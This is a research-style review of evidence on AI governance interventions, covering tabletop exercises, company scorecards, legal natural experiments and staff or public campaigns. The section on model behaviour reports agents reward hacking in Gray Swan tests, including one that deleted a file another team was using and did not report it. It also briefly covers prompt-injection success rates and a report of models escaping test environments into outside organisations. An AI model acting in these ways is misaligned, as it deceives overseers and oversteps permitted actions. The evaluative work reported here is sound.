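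### Role-play and games

In a tabletop exercise, people play the parts of ministers, executives or insurers and respond to an invented crisis. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five such exercises at RAND, along with interviews and earlier research, to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risk without new laws. It proposes that big customers, investors and insurers make safety a condition of doing business. AI developers would keep separate risk teams, with formal routes for staff to raise concerns with senior managers. Smaller companies that use AI would begin by making an executive responsible for it.

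These proposals are sorted by actor, not ranked. Five sessions couldn't support a ranking, since each group plays its crisis once and a single forceful participant can change the outcome. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 people acted as cabinet members. To compare interventions, organisers would have to run the same crisis many times and change one thing, such as whether the government can order a halt. Role-play is better at exposing missing steps. For example, an official playing a minister might find that no one in the room has the legal power to see a company's test results.

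Game models leave out most of real life, but unlike with expert rankings, anyone can rerun them with one condition changed. The KU Leuven model, for example, made it possible to compare the effects of greater fear of a catastrophe with those of a restricted chip supply.

The earlier game between two companies can do the same with a small addition. In that game, c is the loss a company expects from a catastrophe and q is the probability that its rival will pace, and pacing is worthwhile if q > 1/c. Now let a regulator impose an expected fine of f on any company that races. Racing pays 4 − c − f if the rival paces and 1 − c − f if it races, while pacing still pays 3 or −c. Pacing is then worthwhile if q(c + f − 1) > (1 − q)(1 − f), which simplifies to:

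q > (1 − f)/c

Suppose that c is 2, there is no fine, and the managers think there is a 40% chance that the rival will pace. They would pace only if that chance were above 50%, so they race. Any one of three changes could persuade them to pace. Outside evaluators could raise q above 0.5 by confirming that the rival has slowed down, new evidence of danger could raise c above 2.5, or a regulator could set an expected fine above 0.2.

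Weaker versions of the three interventions work only in combination. Suppose the evaluators raise q only to 0.42, the evidence raises c only to 2.2, and the fine is only 0.1. With all three in place, the threshold is 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41, so the company paces, but it races if any one of them is missing. A researcher who tested them one or two at a time would conclude that none of them worked.

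## Scorecards of what companies promised and did

Scorecards assess what real companies have written and done, whereas expert surveys and simulations record what people expect a measure to do. The scorer sets a list of indicators, looks for evidence on each company and adds up the points. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies publish, so anyone can check a score, but a company can also raise its score just by publishing more.

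### From a promise to 30 questions

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, guard model weights and mark AI-generated images. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) examines how far the 16 companies had kept these commitments.

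The promises were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers turned excerpts from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. A company got the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, if its documents named such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection qualified.

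Two researchers separately judged each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The two disagreed on about seven indicators per company, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small gap between two companies' scores means little.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The commitment with the highest average was watermarking and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, at 92%. The lowest was the security of model weights, at 17%, on which 11 companies scored zero and none got all three points. The paper also gives this last average as 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.

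### What a zero and a one can mean

A company that scores zero may have acted without disclosing it. Withholding details is easiest to justify for weight security, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without taking risks.

A zero can also mean that the promise hardly applied. Some of the 11 zeros probably went to signatories that largely do not develop models and have few weights to guard. On watermarking, by contrast, many companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%.

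A little algebra shows what happens when silence and inaction look the same. Let a be the share of promised practices that a company follows, and r the share of those that it documents. Its score is then roughly a × r. A secretive company that follows 90% of the practices and documents half of them scores 45%. An open company that follows only 60% but documents nine-tenths of them scores 54%, so the less careful company ranks higher. (These figures are invented.)

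A score of one is also hard to interpret. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which any seller has reason to advertise. The researchers' automated search covered actions since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year, so companies may have got some points for things they did before they promised anything. The marking was also lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

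Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so they had no comparison group and their results can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, the researchers searched thoroughly and found adequate evidence for only about half of what the signatories had promised. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and the researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment. That would reduce the number of ambiguous zeros, but each company would still be assessing itself.

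### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership might have caused the difference, since the Forum publishes technical guidance meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. If it did, that would be a strong argument for industry consortia. But the members are also large developers with safety staff, lawyers and a lot of public attention, and many of the indicators concern work that only such companies do.

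Part of the gap, at most about three of the 34 percentage points, comes from how companies were scored. Companies earned a point on one indicator for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most of those that earned it did so by being in the Forum.

Early signing by itself seems to explain little of the difference in scores. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but six of the seven July signatories are Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

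The dates when companies joined are more informative. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when evidence collection ended, and each scored 67%, about 26 points above the average non-member. Seven months of meetings and technical reports are unlikely to explain most of that gap, so both companies were probably well ahead when they joined.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. It scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and use. The five Forum members in that sample all scored in the middle. IBM, which is not a member and scored only 53% on the White House commitments, got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to be highly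 transparent.

So most of the 34 points probably reflect which companies join. Many of the companies' documents carry dates, so a researcher could score Amazon and Meta on the same 30 indicators as of April 2024 and again a year later. The researcher could then compare their change with that of companies that did not join, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates companies' promises, whereas the White House scorecard rates what companies could show they had done. The paper, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest,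 at 8%, with a median of 18%.

These scores are low, but the benchmark is demanding and the field is young. It may be fairer to compare them with what the companies have already shown they can write. The last column below combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
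| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by adopting its peers' practices. But one company might not be able to manage every practice at once, since each was written by a company that left out some of the others.

The first row is the most relevant to the argument about management. Companies may score badly on risk analysis because nobody knows how to do it well for AI, and every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept. But the methods of governance are already known, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet the median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Lack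 of knowledge doesn't explain these scores well, so the kind of free advice that helped the Mumbai textile plants would probably not fix the problem.

The frameworks also leave managers much discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often don't make clear who has the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A company can then call a release acceptable because a rival has already released something equally dangerous, which would let the whole industry lower its standards.

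Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made commitments, not whether they kept them. A company could write a precise rule, break it, and still get a higher score for having written it. Large developers also have a reason to write vague rules, because California can now fine them for violating their own frameworks, and vague rules are harder to violate.

### Whether repeated scoring changed the companies

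Nonprofits and universities also use scorecards to put pressure on companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record of the scorecards here, with three editions of 100 indicators each. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that scoring can change what companies publish. The team collected public information itself for the first edition, but required each company to submit a report for the second. Every company scored in both years disclosed something new. On average, companies made new information public on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Because they published it in reports written for the index, most of it probably would not have come out that year otherwise.

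But the increase was in disclosure. Several companies gained points by stating for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. This may have helped outsiders, but it did not require the companies to treat anyone differently.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team changed the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The team also had to gather the evidence itself for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had submitted reports the year before. These changes do not explain the whole fall. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The table shows the falls that Wan and colleagues list for companies they scored in both years.

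| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Of the four factors, the index seems to have had a high p for disclosure in 2024 but a low d, because some of the openness lasted only as long as the companies cooperated. The index is also slow to produce, and the 2025 edition took the team a year.

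The companies' scores still ranged widely, from 14 to 95, as one would expect if managers have real discretion over how much to disclose. But the three top scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, so demanding customers may explain some of the spread.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. For its summer edition, the institute's staff compiled evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas. Each expert was free to decide which indicators mattered most. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Among the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, Meta's grade rose, four grades fell and three stayed the same. Some grades may have changed because the summer edition had two new indicators, on safety incidents and military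 use, and one new expert.

By this fourth edition, the companies had known for some time what the reviewers valued, yet the four highest-ranked ones weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement. It also fits the pattern from the argument over managers' discretion, in which a company will answer a questionnaire but will not fall behind competitors to get a better grade.

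Some companies don't answer the questionnaire. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the institute welcomed replies from five companies as a win for transparency. The institute again received five replies in summer 2026, but xAI had stopped replying. Because the institute counts a reply as an indicator, a company gets some credit for replying, regardless of its answers.

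Some of the scorecards also share evidence or researchers. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its section on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers did the grading. Two researchers on the White House study also worked on the transparency index. So when two scorecards both rank Anthropic's framework first, the findings may be only partly independent.

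Scorecards may have more effect through the other people who use them. Kogen (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, studied an older ranking of technology companies on users' rights through internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had strengthened social movements. Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, this may matter more than everything the companies disclosed voluntarily, because a legal duty still applies when a company no longer wants to disclose.

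### Paper scores and model behaviour

These scorecards all depend heavily on documents. Another approach is to test what a company's models do. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures cheating, or reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

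The next table compares some of the cheating rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* with two of the paper scores.

| Company | White House commitments | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% |
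| Google | 77% | C | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, the paper scores seem to match the cheating results fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank in the same order on cheating as on the White House commitments, and xAI does badly on both measures for which it has a result. But three companies would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, Google falls below xAI on cheating.

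The scores of Google's models differ by as much as 55 percentage points, compared with 62 points between the best and worst of all 20 models in the ranking. This spread is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the repeated runs added no information, leaving each model with only 25 independent results, the gap between Neon and Flash would be about five times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The gap between Neon and Hydrogen is less certain and might depend on which scenarios Gray Swan wrote.

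Google's board, ownership structure and whistleblowing policy are the same for Neon and Flash, so they can't by themselves explain why one model cheats eight times as often as the other. Google may have improved its methods between the two models' generations. It may also put more safety work into its most capable models than into the Flash line, which it sells as faster and cheaper. Or the training tasks may have differed. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

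The company still matters. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, which would be unlikely if a model's ranking were unrelated to the company that made it. But models from the same company also share engineers, training data and test environments, any of which could produce such a cluster even if the board and the safety framework had no effect.

The gap does reflect on Google's governance, because a company that enforced a limit of, say, 10% on this behaviour for every release would not have released Flash with a rate of 62.8%. Either Google had no such limit, its own tests gave a much lower figure, or it released the model anyway. A scorer who reads the company's framework cannot tell which of these happened, and one who looks only at the flagship model will miss the problem. Wang and colleagues used the flagship wherever an indicator concerned a particular model.

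As with the weighting of scorecards, the choice of what to measure affects how models rank in tests. According to iAfrica, two Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Testers also define cheating differently. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts actions that go outside a test's permitted scope or that its rules explicitly prohibit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or working out an answer from nearby data.

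The Google figures are a reason to choose interventions that reach individual models. A new board committee would affect cheating only if somebody applied its decisions to each training run, whereas a business customer can compare two models from the same company and buy the one that cheats less. Evaluators could also use the spread in cheating rates among a company's models as a measure that doesn't depend on its documents. If a company adopts and enforces a limit for all its models, the worst rates should fall towards the best ones within a few releases.

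## Before-and-after comparisons of AI companies

The public trackers of how AI models behave are too new to show whether publishing the results changes companies. In an older series of tests, outsiders measured software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, named the companies that made it, and later measured again.

### The facial analysis audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a much more even mix of skin tones than earlier test sets. All three products had error rates of at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and did worst on darker-skinned women.

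The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018, naming the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
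| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

The average error at the named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, which was lower than the auditors found. However, it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

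A difference-in-differences estimate would subtract the change at Amazon and Kairos from the change at the named companies. Nobody can do this, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. But some arithmetic narrows down the answer. Let b be the average error rate of those two companies in May 2017. By August 2018 it was 26.9%, so it had fallen by b − 26.9 points, while the named companies' average had fallen by 22.5. The extra fall at the named companies was therefore:

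22.5 − (b − 26.9) = 49.4 − b

If Amazon and Kairos started with a 30.0% error rate, like the named companies, the named companies' error rate fell by 19.4 points more than theirs. The two groups improved equally only if Amazon and Kairos started at 49.4%, which is about the error rate of a coin toss. Products on sale were probably more accurate than that, so the named companies almost certainly improved more.

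Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it contributed to the improvements. But IBM released its new version just 66 days after hearing from the auditors, so it may already have been working on one. The researchers also chose the comparison companies for unusual reasons, adding Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon after reports that police were using its software. Kairos therefore knew about the problem without having been named, but its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

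### What the audits left alone

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products on more tasks in October 2019, using 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. By then the second audit had named Amazon, and Amazon had released a new version of its product. Clarifai, a smaller company, had never been publicly audited. The next table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the groups that each product handled best and worst.

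| Company | Gender | Age | Celebrity's name | Smile | Finding the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (audited) | 0.3 | 29.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Amazon (audited) | 0.5 | 29.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Clarifai (not audited) | 19.1 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Amazon's result strengthens the case that publicly naming companies works. In 2018 Amazon had not yet been audited and performed poorly on gender, but a year after the retest it did about as well as Microsoft. The two tests used different photographs, so the difference between Amazon's scores doesn't measure its improvement. However, Clarifai had a large gap on the later photographs, which suggests that easier photographs don't fully explain Amazon's better result.

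The age column suggests that the companies fixed what the auditors had measured and little else. Raji and colleagues drew this conclusion cautiously. It needs caution because nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so they might once have been even larger. The evidence that the companies neglected what the audits did not measure also comes mostly from one task, and the audited companies had fairly small gaps on some other tasks that the audits had not covered, such as finding the face.

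Even fully fixing gender classification would have prevented little of the harm people feared most from this technology, because police look for suspects with face matching, which is a different task. The US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Of the four factors, p seems to have been high for the audits, but h, the harm avoided, was limited because they tested gender classification.

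### New laws as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that affects some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to any study. A law can provide one if it takes effect on a fixed date or applies only above a threshold.

| Law | Date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
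| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Powers for the European Commission to enforce duties that began a year earlier |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registration, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent audits of large developers |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as partly a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the reasons for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

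No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether SB 53 or the EU's rules changed how companies test, release or use their models. The closest, *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), measures changes to companies' frontier safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies and checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed the important changes. For revisions that came with an account, 64% of the important changes were "silent", meaning that the account did not say which commitment had changed or did not say in which direction. If mentioning the general type of commitment counts as disclosure, 30% were silent. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are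 less certain than the general pattern.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish the new version of their framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. If this made companies more open, the share of silent changes should have fallen after January 2026, but it rose from 60% in the three revisions before that date to 67% in the five after it.

That comparison mixes different companies, though, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear both before and after. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined share barely changed, from 61% to 63%. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, which made 44 important changes. Zhu argues that the duty requires the wrong document, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

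*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes companies' first responses to AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and Anthropic gave the most detail. None of the disclosures was specific enough to help anyone change how companies handle data. AB 2013 also took effect in January 2026, so a researcher who found that disclosure increased that winter could not easily attribute the increase to either law.

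SB 53 is hard to test because it mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reprinted in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted the kind of framework the law requires. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, found that the stricter bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such a law may mainly stop companies from dropping a practice later. In that case, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, even if the law had prevented a decline.

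The EU's two dates look more useful. Companies had the duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them, so a change in August 2026 might show what enforcement adds. But Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations. OpenAI had made a similar admission that summer. If companies tightened their controls in August, these incidents would explain it at least as well as the Commission's new powers.

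### A study of the Illinois audits

The Illinois audits offer a better opportunity because they differ more from what companies already do and researchers still have a year to collect baseline data. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that even the companies' fuller new frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. A study could go as follows.

1. Researchers choose one main outcome, such as the share of test runs in which a new model breaks an explicit restriction. They keep the tasks secret so that companies can't train for them. Half the tasks cover dangers that the auditors will examine, and half cover behaviour outside the audits' scope. If only the first half improves, the audits have had the same narrow effect as the facial analysis audits may have had.
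2. They publish the outcome and the method of analysis before 2028.
3. They test every model that the companies release in 2027, along with older models that are still available, ideally including some from before the law passed. Several rounds of results would show whether the two groups were already on different paths.
4. They divide the companies by size. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains. Developers above both lines would be the audited group, and those above only the first would be the comparison group.
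5. They repeat the tests in 2028 and 2029 and subtract the comparison group's change from the audited group's.

Some companies will cross the revenue line during the study, which helps because their exposure starts at a different time. Using these different start times in the comparison is called staggered difference-in-differences. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) applies this method to software developers at one firm, comparing each developer's output before and after they began to use AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because early users were far more productive even before they started using AI. Companies that volunteer for an early audit probably differ from other companies in a similar way.

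The method of analysis matters as much as the choice of outcome. In this invented result, the two groups start at different levels.

| | 2027 | 2028 | Change in points | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited companies | 12% | 6% | −6 | −50% |
| Comparison companies | 24% | 16% | −8 | −33% |

The audited companies improved by two percentage points less than the unaudited ones, which makes the audits look useless or even harmful, but they improved more in proportion to where they started. Researchers who chose between these scales after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion they liked.

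### What would break the study

The comparison group may be very small, because training a frontier model costs so much that few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can do it. Those few may also build quite different products from the larger companies. Changing the revenue threshold wouldn't help much, since the companies that matter most are all far above it.

Small numbers also make real differences hard to distinguish from chance. Zhu compared three revisions that companies had explained in prose with five that they had explained in itemised lists, and the silent shares were 70% and 61% respectively. Across the 56 possible ways to assign those labels to the eight revisions, differences this large were common enough (p = 0.13) that chance could easily explain the result. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) warns that a standard joint test for differences in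 earlier trends raises false alarms too often, even with firms grouped into about 40 industries. This is a reason to distrust the usual formulas when comparing only eight companies.

Companies may also act before a law takes effect. Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 ahead of time, and the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or expanded frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Suppose that the audited companies' rate falls from 12% to 9% during 2027, as they prepare, and then to 6% in 2028. A study that uses the end of 2027 as its baseline would attribute only half of the improvement to the audits. An earlier baseline fixes this, but it leaves more time for other causes to affect the rate.

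Those other causes include laws elsewhere. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, even if the developer is based elsewhere, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers may apply the strictest of these rules everywhere (the Brussels Effect), and smaller ones may copy them to reassure customers or because they expect to cross the revenue threshold. This spillover would make the audits look less effective than they are.

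Jumps in capability are probably the worst problem for before-and-after comparisons. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the year after SB 53 passed, models went from posing hypothetical risks to finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. A more capable model may find more ways round a restriction, so a rate that stays at 12% could mean that the audits did nothing or that they prevented a large increase. Comparing only models of similar capability could correct for this, but if the audits lead a company to delay its most capable model, the comparison would miss one of their most important effects.

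A narrower question, whether New York's law speeds up reporting in California, avoids several of these problems. Since January 2026, large developers have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, and from January 2027 they will have 72 hours to report one to New York, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. California officials could record the delay between each incident and its report in 2026, then use those delays as a baseline for 2027, counting only incidents that both laws cover. Reporting delays depend much less on how capable the models are. If California's reports also start to arrive within three days, New York's law has probably changed how companies report in California. If they still arrive on day 14, companies are treating the states separately, and comparisons between states become more credible.

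## Case reports of pressure from workers, investors, customers, the press and the public

Laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well, but workers, reporters and campaigners have been trying to change AI companies' decisions since at least 2018. The evidence on their efforts is mostly case reports, which describe who objected, what the company did next and sometimes what reason its managers gave. A good case report can show that events happened in the right order for a campaign to have worked, but it rarely shows what the company would have done without the campaign.

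### Staff letters at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The two best-known successes were at Google. The company was helping with Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme to classify the content of drone video. After leaks to the press in 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Cihon and colleagues recount that management then pulled Google out. Later that year, another leak revealed Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. More than 1,000 employees signed a letter about it, and Google dropped the project.

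Similar letters failed elsewhere. Microsoft employees asked their company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, but Microsoft bid and won. Amazon employees objected to police use of Rekognition, the company's facial recognition software, and about 8,700 signed a letter on climate change that asked Amazon to stop helping oil companies extract oil. Amazon's managers refused both requests at the time. The number of signatures doesn't seem to decide the result, since the climate letter had more than twice as many as the Maven letter, though Amazon also employs far more people.

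How successful the pressure looks in these cases depends on when the researcher stops following them. Staff objected to the JEDI contract in 2018, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight over Amazon's losing bid. A researcher who recorded only the objection and the cancellation would wrongly credit the staff with ending the contract.

The Maven case looks less impressive with time. Other contractors carried on the work, so s (the share of the benefit that rivals do not undo) was probably close to zero for people under the drones. Google also published principles in 2018 that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. For nearly seven years, the pledge protected employees who didn't want to work on weapons, which is a real benefit but a different one from reducing drone warfare.

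### The withdrawal from police facial recognition

Amazon's shareholders rejected resolutions on Rekognition in May 2019 and May 2020. Two weeks after the second vote, Amazon announced it would not let police use Rekognition for a year. IBM had said two days earlier that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. The day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed its use.

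Cihon and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to "a nexus of activity" by nonprofits, the public, governments and managers. That is probably right, since every simpler explanation fits only some of the facts, but it doesn't help anyone choose among these sources of pressure.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Audits had found high error rates for darker-skinned women | Amazon's poor result had been public since early 2019 |
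| Protest | All three companies acted within three weeks of a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd | Clearview AI, a specialist supplier, kept selling to police |
| Rivals' moves | Amazon followed IBM by two days, and Microsoft followed Amazon by one | IBM had nobody to follow |
| Managers' own choice | Each company set different terms | All three acted in the same week |

The causes probably also depended on one another. The audits gave protesters a specific complaint, the protests made the sales embarrassing, and IBM's exit made the remaining sellers more conspicuous. Internal documents could settle some of this. For example, if Amazon had drafted its announcement before IBM's announcement, it probably wasn't copying IBM. But no document could show what percentage of the decision was due to research, protest or imitation.

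Amazon's owners, staff and small revenue from police facial recognition hardly changed between the first shareholder vote and June 2020. The big changes were the protests and IBM's exit, so one or both probably prompted Amazon's decision. They came within two weeks of each other, which makes it hard to say which mattered more.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. The algorithms included chatbots, hiring tools, and software that decides how many hours of home care a disabled person gets. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and still used the other 16.

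The researchers built a timeline of each campaign from news articles, court documents, social media posts and other public material, then sorted the events into six phases.

1. **Discovery.** People learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with software for predicting crime for more than a year before a report made this public.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their care.
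3. **Dissemination.** Critics spread the word. Oregon decided to stop using a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, although the pilot had run for four years.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers, denies the problem or says nothing. An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a woman who had criticised its chatbot of lying, then retracted the accusation.
5. **Decision.** The owner or a government repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or ends its use.
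6. **Death.** The owner winds the system down and may compensate people. Most owners in the collection did not revisit decisions the algorithm had already made.

Campaigns can repeat or skip phases, and Johnson and colleagues did not intend the list as instructions. They also identified seven factors that seemed to affect whether an organisation gave up an algorithm and how long it took.

| Factor | Abandonment is easier or faster when |
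|---|---|
| Users or subjects | People use the product themselves, instead of having an agency use it on them |
| Value proposition | The owner has stated openly what the algorithm is for, so critics can contest it |
| Dependencies | Few other systems rely on it |
| Public notice | People hear about it before it goes into use |
| Access | Outsiders can test it |
| Visibility | The criticism spreads widely or gets press coverage |
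| Regulation | Policymakers are willing to ban it |

Some of these factors make frontier AI easier to campaign against, and others make it harder. Anybody can use a public chatbot and post its worst answers. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and they may not know that it exists. Businesses also increasingly rely on a few companies' models, which makes those models harder to withdraw. All the relevant policies the researchers found banned the use of a technology, not its development. The researchers warn that their scheme may not fit general-purpose AI.

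Most of the abandonments were the owner's choice. Those that required a court or regulator to enforce existing law took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to get a settlement. The difference in speed is some evidence that public pressure works faster than litigation, but the comparison is biased against litigation because cases in which the owner gives in quickly seldom reach court.

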